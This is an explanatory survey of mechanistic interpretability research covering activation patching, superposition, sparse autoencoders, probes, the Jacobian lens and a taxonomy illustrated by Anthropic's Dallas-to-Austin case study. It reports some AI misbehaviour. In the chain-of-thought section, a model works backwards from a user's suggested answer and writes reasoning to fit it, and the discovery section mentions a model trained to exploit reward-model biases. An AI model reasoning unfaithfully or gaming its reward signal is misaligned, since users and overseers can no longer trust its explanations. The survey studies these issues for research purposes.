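# A taxonomy of mechanistic interpretability research: discovery, localization, circuits, steering, implicit reasoning and unfaithful chain of thought

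## What mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, step by step, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, so a person with access to them can follow every multiplication and still not know why the model answers "Paris" and not "Rome". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is a file of machine instructions. The paper begins with toy models of at most two layers and describes doing the same for large models as very far off. Most research in the field now concerns large language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017.

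### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text keeps its own vector, and every layer of the network adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

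A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each computes a new vector from the current state of the stream and adds the result back in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in a form that comes down to this:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + feed-forward

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l. The attention block computes its term from x(l), and the feed-forward block then computes its term from the sum of x(l) and the attention term. After the last layer (the 96th in GPT-3), the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

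Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the output of every block. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of the logit for "Paris" came from one block in layer 20. However, the sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input, this step mostly just reweights the terms, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. The terms also depend on one another. A block in layer 20 computes its output from what earlier blocks added, so removing an early term changes many later ones.

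An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another, and no other part of the network moves information between positions. One half of a head's calculation scores the available positions to determine where the information comes from, and the other half determines what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the importance of heads with a transformer that has no layers. It can use only the current token, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

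The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It typically computes four times as many numbers as the stream has entries, passes each through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. Each of these intermediate numbers is one neuron's activation. ("Activation" is also used loosely for any number or vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input.) A neuron's input weights determine which pattern activates it, and its output weights determine the vector it adds to the stream. As a rule of thumb, attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward blocks transform it and supply stored facts. Many current models add gates to the feed-forward block, which change its internal arithmetic, but the block still adds its output to the stream.

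### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a name having already occurred. Researchers mostly look for features as directions in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. If two features with directions W1 and W2 are present at strengths a1 and a2, the activation is a1·W1 + a2·W2. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they conceded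 that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal test that strengthening or suppressing a feature must change the associated behaviour. They also warn that a direction that passes this test may be only one of several places where the model represents the same concept.

Neurons in large language models seem rarely to stand for a single feature, though some in vision models come close, such as those that detect curves. Most of the difficulty in interpreting neurons comes from polysemantic ones, which fire for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An observer can infer little from its activation, and switching it off disturbs the processing of all four. The entries of the residual stream are hard to interpret for a different reason.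 In a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a natural thing to examine. No such operation singles out the entries of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself.

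According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons, using directions that overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Features stored in overlapping directions interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the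 cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. If features are rare, few of them occur together, and the network can tolerate or filter out this interference.

Those were toy networks, and the researchers who built them thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons in a language model are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers, in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. The hypothesis has still shaped the field's tools. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are meant to separate superposed features. They are small networks that rewrite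 an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### Observing an activation and intervening on it

Researchers can read a model's activations or change them, and the two methods support different conclusions. One way to read activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the activations at layer 10, for example. Another is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at layer 10, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

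Ablation is the bluntest way to do this. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Neither method is selective. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component that carries any of this information may spoil the answer, and the experimenter cannot tell which piece mattered.

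### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching gets around this by replacing an activation with one from another run of the same model, on a prompt that differs only in the property of interest. The standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The model favours "Paris".
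2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". With invented numbers the three runs might look like this:

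| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Patched | 15 | 12 | 3 |

To compare components and prompts, researchers normalise the effect:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the example, the score is (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so patching this one component recovers three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head or every layer and plots the scores. Some scores may fall below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for a close variant of the formula.

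One advantage of the logit difference is that it doesn't change when a component raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally, perhaps because the component signals that a city name comes next. But it can mislead when a patch only damages the model. If both logits come out the same, the difference is 0 and the normalised effect is 3/8, or 0.375, even though the patch has restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits as well.

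They also stress that the direction of the patch matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If a component C gives the right signal only when both A and B do, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone has no effect because B still gives the right signal, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Transformers do contain such redundancy, including "backup" heads that become active only when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim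 and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

The results of patching also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum can find components that distinguish the two landmarks, but it misses components that treat both prompts alike, even if the answer depends heavily on them. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark, and this can change the result considerably. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 of the feed-forward blocks, while the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped names. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they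 prefer swapping. The literature also calls these methods causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, sometimes using a term for one variant and sometimes for all of them.

### What counts as "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on vision models that he and other OpenAI researchers published on the site Distill from March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out some behaviour, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. Several of the researchers later moved to Anthropic and used the term in their work on language models.

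The term has since spread well beyond that use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses. In the narrow technical sense, the work must identify causal mechanisms among the network's intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals counts, including a probe used without intervention. The narrow cultural sense covers all work from one research community, many of whose members were drawn in by concern about the risks of advanced AI. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. The cultural senses don't help much in sorting studies, because they describe who did the work. For example, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that in a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique.

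Barez and colleagues use a definition close to the narrow technical sense, with two criteria. The analysis must engage with model internals, meaning intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters. It must also support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering (altering activations to change what the model does). Probing alone doesn't meet the causal criterion, but it does once researchers use the direction they found to intervene on the model. The criteria are sensible but generous, because a study can meet them by showing that an intervention changes a behaviour, which is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it, as they acknowledge.

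A stricter proposal, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say has not caught on widely, would reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace the complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude some of the field's best-known results, such as the explanation of induction heads. These heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to the token that came after it. The explanation covers only that stage, not how the network recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns what the head found into a prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also asks for end-to-end explanations, and adds that they must be falsifiable.

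Much of the work that researchers publish as mechanistic interpretability satisfies only the broad technical definition. Purely behavioural tests, which compare a model's inputs with its outputs, fall outside both technical definitions. Barez and colleagues still want them used alongside mechanistic work, since they take few resources to run and an odd result can show researchers which behaviour is worth investigating inside the network.

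## The six categories and the question each one asks

The criteria for what counts as mechanistic do not distinguish a study that finds a feature for French text from one that works out how a model adds two numbers. The six categories below sort research by the question each study addresses. This working division is not standard. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, put both probing and circuit discovery under localizing.

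| Category | Question | Output | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What does the model represent? | A feature, usually a direction in activation space, with a label | The feature is active on varied examples of the concept and rarely on anything else, and changing it alters related behaviour |
| Localization | Where is a given piece of information or behaviour? | A set of components, layers or token positions | Intervening there changes the behaviour, and the same intervention elsewhere has much less effect |
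| Circuits | How do the parts compute the result together? | A graph of connected components or features | Changing one part affects the later parts as the graph predicts, and the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour |
| Steering | What happens if someone changes the activations? | An intervention with a measured effect | The behaviour shifts as intended on new prompts, and the researcher has measured the side effects |
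| Implicit reasoning | What does the model infer without writing it down? | An account of the unwritten intermediate steps | The intermediate result is present, changing it changes the answer, and a memorised answer cannot explain the outcome |
| Chain-of-thought (CoT) unfaithfulness | Does the written reasoning match the process behind the answer? | A finding of match or mismatch, for one text or as a rate over many | Something that influenced the answer is missing from the text, or a step in the text played no part in the answer |

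In localization, the researcher already knows what to look for, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and searches for where the model stores it. In discovery, the researcher starts from the activations and asks what they represent. A list of twelve important attention heads is a localization result, and it becomes a circuit once the researcher can also say which heads feed into which and what information passes between them. Steering doesn't require a location or a circuit, since a vector may make a model more polite even if nobody knows why it works. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may identify and causally validate a mechanism and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

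### Activities and phenomena

The table contains two kinds of category. Four are research activities (discovery, localization, circuits and steering), and two are model behaviors (implicit reasoning and CoT unfaithfulness). A study can therefore belong to one category of each kind.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a typical case in which Biran and co-workers (2024) studied questions whose answer depends on an unstated intermediate entity, called the bridge entity. They found that the model identifies this entity in early layers and uses it in later ones to complete the inference. This is localization research on implicit reasoning.

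Four activities and two phenomena give eight possible pairs, but many studies involve only an activity or only a phenomenon. The work on induction heads describes a circuit and concerns neither phenomenon. In a purely behavioural test of CoT faithfulness, the researcher changes the prompt and reads what the model writes. Such a test concerns a phenomenon but involves none of the four activities, and it isn't mechanistic by either technical definition.

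The case for giving implicit reasoning and unfaithful chain of thought (CoT) their own categories is that each requires a kind of evidence that the four activities do not. A study of implicit reasoning has to rule out that the model memorised the answer, and a study of CoT unfaithfulness has to compare the model's internal process with the text it wrote. A tidier scheme would keep only the four activities and treat reasoning as one subject among many, alongside factual recall or the refusal of harmful requests.

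### One prompt in all six categories

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts "Austin" with 98% probability. A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

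Discovery supplies the features that the other tests depend on. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that stands in for the model's feed-forward blocks. They labelled features by reading the passages where each was active and checking which tokens it made more likely. Several features active on the Dallas prompt respond to text about Texas in general, not to any one city. Each represents something slightly different, and the researchers grouped them by hand under the label "Texas". Some labels depend on what a feature does in this prompt. For example, they put a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in the group "say Austin" because it promotes the token "Austin" most strongly.

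The discovery claim is that the model represents Texas while processing a prompt that never mentions it. Reading examples supports this claim but doesn't establish how often the same features are active on unrelated text. A count would help. The Dallas case study doesn't include one for the Texas features, but Lindsey and colleagues made one for a different feature, in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers. The feature, which represents those biases, was active on all 100 short prompts in dialogue format and on only 1 of the 100 without that formatting.

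To find the circuit, the researchers computed an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows represent the effects of one feature on another. The "Dallas" features, with some help from those for "state", activate "Texas". In parallel, "capital" activates a group of features called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". Another arrow runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

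The graph describes a replacement model built around the transcoder, so for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself it is only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues returned to the original model and suppressed one group of features at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model named the capitals of other states.
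- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

These results fit the graph, though the procedure guarantees part of the fit. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer must respond as the graph's direct arrows predict. They therefore give most weight to the changes in the model's answers, which are not guaranteed. The Dallas case study also does not report running the circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, which would measure the circuit's faithfulness. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains that such graphs show what information attention heads move between positions but not why they move it. The circuit therefore does not show how the last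 position comes to attend to what the model has worked out about Dallas.

The claim about implicit reasoning is that the answer depends on Texas as an intermediate step. If it does, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. The researchers ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with features from four more prompts:

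| Features put in place of Texas | City in the prompt that supplied them | Injection strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The prompt in every row was still about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The three places that aren't American states needed a stronger injection, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a mechanism that was handling a state.

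This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step. If "Austin" came only from a memorised sentence, replacing the representation of the state should not change the answer to the matching capital five times out of five. But the model may also use the shortcut, and the paper concludes that two-step and shortcut reasoning coexist. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is less careful and describes the model as combining independent facts instead of repeating a memorised response.

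The swap doesn't show how strong the shortcut normally is. The researchers didn't suppress the "Dallas" features, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin" when the model answered "Sacramento". However, they had pushed the Texas features below zero, which may itself have made "Austin" less likely. Setting the Texas features to exactly zero, without adding another state, would give a better estimate. The result also comes from a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in one context, with no guarantee that it is general.

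For localization, the detailed graph assigns each feature to a layer and a token position, but the Dallas case study doesn't test whether the position matters. The paper's study of rhyming does include such a test. Before the model writes a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at each position in turn, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. A similar test for the Dallas case would swap Texas for California at one position at a time, then at one layer at a time, and record where the answer changes. Patching the whole residual stream from the Oakland prompt would be simpler but less precise. At the position of the city name, it would replace the city along with the state, so a change in the answer wouldn't show where the model represents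 Texas.

The swap is a steering intervention because it changes the model's behaviour by changing its activations. The researchers used it to test whether the answer passes through Texas, and one prompt and five replacements were enough for that. They would not be enough to support a claim about steering, which would require showing that the same California features work on other questions, such as which city is the largest in the state containing Dallas. It would also require measuring the damage, for example by checking whether the model could still answer unrelated questions correctly with the swap in place.

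The Dallas prompt cannot test CoT faithfulness, because the model answers immediately without writing any reasoning. A researcher would first have to ask the model to write out its reasoning, and it would probably write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researcher would then trace the answer to see whether it depended on Texas or came through the direct link from Dallas. If it came only through the direct link, the written reasoning would misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even though the geography is correct.

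Lindsey and colleagues tested arithmetic this way. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the graph contained the step the model had written down, the square root of 64. When the model was asked for the cosine of 23423 and the user suggested an answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would produce that answer. When the user suggested a different answer, the model wrote different reasoning that ended at the new one.

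Anthropic's summary includes a third arithmetic case that looks similar but falls just outside the category. Asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The traced computation instead runs two paths in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Claude's account of the process is wrong, but it isn't a chain of thought because Claude gave it after the answer.

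### Sorting by claim, not by tool

The Dallas study used a steering intervention, but it belongs under circuits and implicit reasoning because it claims that the model reaches "Austin" through Texas. Studies are classified by the claims they make, not the tools they use, since most tools in the field serve several purposes. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a public library for finding circuits made of features, but someone who used it only to list which features are active on a prompt would be doing discovery.

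Zhang and colleagues tag more than 200 papers by method, which helps an engineer who wants to know what a technique has been useful for. But sorting by method also groups together studies with very different conclusions. Suppose two teams each train a probe to read the state from the activations at layer 10. One reports that the information is there, and the other reports that the model uses it to find the capital. The first makes a localization claim, and the second makes a claim about implicit reasoning, which a probe alone can't support. Barez and colleagues similarly set out which claims each method in their survey supports and how strongly.

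The rule places a study according to what it claims, even when that claim is too strong. The last column of the table then shows what evidence is missing. The second team's paper belongs under implicit reasoning but is a weak example of it. The rule applies to individual claims, so a long paper may need several entries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Dallas case falls under circuits and implicit reasoning, and the cosine case falls under circuits and CoT unfaithfulness.

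## Discovery: finding what a model represents

Discovery is the search for the features a model has. Some researchers start from the activations with no list of properties in mind, while others name a property in advance and test whether the model represents it. A claim about where the property is represented, such as in layer 10 and not in layer 20, belongs to localization.

"Discovery" also has two related uses. Circuit discovery is the search for the connected parts that carry out a known behaviour, and it belongs under circuits. Researchers also use the word for learning something about the world by studying a model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented chess concepts, and kept those that another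 network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. Afterwards, all four picked AlphaZero's move more often on new positions, but four players are too few to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice.

Finding the directions was discovery in the sense used here. Teaching them to people was a further step, and it doesn't apply to most features because they represent concepts people already know, such as French.

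### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes it hard to find features without a list of what to look for, because single neurons don't correspond to individual features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the features' directions from a large sample of activations, on the assumption that only a few are present at any one token. Barez and colleagues trace the method to sparse coding research dating back to the 1990s.

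The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, which training usually keeps at length 1, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss:

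loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes each active entry in proportion to its magnitude, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Take an activation with two numbers, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary with three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 1 and the decoder's offset zero. The encoder could describe the activation in several ways:

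| f | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Two entries can reproduce the activation exactly, but one entry does so with a smaller penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of a feature, the penalty has pushed the SAE towards the right description. In the bottom row, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error, so the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly the feature is present. Many later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

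Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The SAE rewrote the layer's activations in terms of more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human evaluator then scored how well each neuron and feature made sense, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the evaluator could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called this threshold very subjective.

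Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated answers.

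The dictionaries were far from complete, however. About 65% of the entries in the largest one were never active, and only about 60% of London's boroughs had an entry, although Claude could name them all when asked. A larger dictionary might fill such gaps, but *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a big enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Even if a model computes with a set of basic directions, many of them might not match any concept people find meaningful.

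### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. With a 512-entry dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With about 4,000 entries, they found three. One responded mostly to the letters in such strings, another to the digits, and the third to strings that encoded readable text. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three descriptions may be true, so splitting isn't necessarily an error, but it means that the size of a dictionary is weak evidence of how many features the model has.

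Absorption is a worse problem because it makes labels wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that represent the first letter of a word. They found one that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words but inactive on "short". The SAE had a separate feature for the word "short", which encoded the first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty produces this result. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Using both entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" entry that includes the S, plus an "S" entry with an exception for "short". The same reduction is possible wherever one feature implies another, and Chanin and colleagues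 confirmed the effect in hundreds of SAEs. The label would look accurate to anyone reading examples where the "S" entry is active, because the exceptions appear only where it is inactive. Such exceptions would matter much more in a feature for deception or dangerous chemistry.

The random seed, which sets the numbers training starts from, also affects the result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and changed only the seed between runs. Only about 30% of the features were shared. Some of the rest may be real features, if the model has more than one dictionary can hold, and others may be artefacts of training. The 30% figure doesn't distinguish between the two, so a claim that rests on a single feature ought to be checked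 in a run with a different seed.

A high interpretability score doesn't show that a dictionary reflects what a model has learned, either. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, also produce many entries that seem to make sense, and the usual aggregate scores often fail to distinguish random transformers from trained ones. This may be because the text itself has many properties that each occur rarely, and a random network largely preserves that structure. An SAE could then recover these properties without showing that the model uses them.

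### Probes and what they establish

A researcher who already has a property in mind can train a probe. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

To test for past tense, for example, a researcher collects activations from a few thousand labelled sentences, fits w and b on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. The weights w give a candidate direction for tense. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this research to 2016–2019, when researchers found that probes could recover many grammatical and other properties.

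Testing a probe on new sentences matters because activations have many dimensions. A linear probe on activations with 1,600 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 1,601 examples in general position, so high accuracy on its training data may not be evidence that the model represents the labelled property. Even good accuracy on new sentences can mislead if they repeat words from the training data, because a probe for parts of speech might have memorised that "dog" is a noun.

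Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this happens. They gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, and trained the same probe to predict these meaningless tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. On ELMo, an early language model, the results for parts of speech were roughly as follows:

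| Probe | Real task | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task. But the small neural network learned meaningless labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property the probe reads. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data where a property such as tense didn't help with the task, and probes could still recover the property. A model computes its activations from words, and the activations retain much information about those words whether or not later layers use it. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the directions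 from which a linear probe could read it and checked whether the model's word predictions got worse. How easily a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much removing it hurt those predictions.

For some purposes, such as flagging harmful requests, a signal only needs to be reliable, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes on this task in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on a different set that included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

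A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using only the best SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded part of the relevant signal. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

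*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more broadly, on 113 datasets, including under conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, where SAEs might have been expected to help. SAE-based probes won on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage overall. Neither result is strong evidence against using SAEs for discovery, because in both comparisons the researchers knew which property they wanted and had labelled examples of it, conditions that should favour a supervised method. A probe trained to detect harmful intent can't be used to find other properties that the model represents but nobody thought to label.

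### Reading activations in words

SAEs and probes output numbers, and somebody has to supply the labels. The logit lens avoids that step because it outputs a list of tokens. But it assumes that a middle layer already represents words in the form that the last layer uses. Where that assumption fails, the list can be gibberish even though the model is working normally.

The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each number in the intermediate one. The researcher computes this table on many prompts and takes the average, J. If u is the unembedding vector for a token, the two lenses score that token on an activation x in the following way (leaving out layer normalisation):

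logit lens: u·x

Jacobian lens: u·(J·x)

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The vector for "the" is (1, 0), the vector for "France" is (0, 1), and the activation is (1, 0). The logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "France" a score of 0. Now suppose that the later layers typically add twice the first number to the second. J·x is then (1, 2), so "the" still scores 1 but "France" scores 2. The logit lens misses this because it applies the unembedding directly to the activation, without accounting for the later layers.

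Averaging over prompts is meant to remove connections that hold only in one context. For example, a representation of onions may well make "French" more likely in a recipe for onion soup, but not in most texts. However, J then describes the later layers only on average, and they may behave quite differently on a particular prompt. The lens also gives its readings as single tokens, so it reveals little about anything that has no one-word name.

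Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to study which of Claude's representations the model can put into words. When they asked Claude what it was thinking about, it named concepts that were active in the part of the activation that the lens reads. When they inserted a concept there, Claude reported that one. Telling Claude to think about a topic without mentioning it made the topic appear there too. The lens also picked up unstated middle steps in answering a question. For example, when they asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" appeared, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "China" changed the answer to China's currency.

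The insertions are the strongest evidence here, because they show that the lens identifies something that affects both Claude's reports and its answers. The researchers compare this part of the activation to a "global workspace", a term from psychology for information that many brain processes share and that a person can report. The comparison concerns access to information, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether Claude has experiences.

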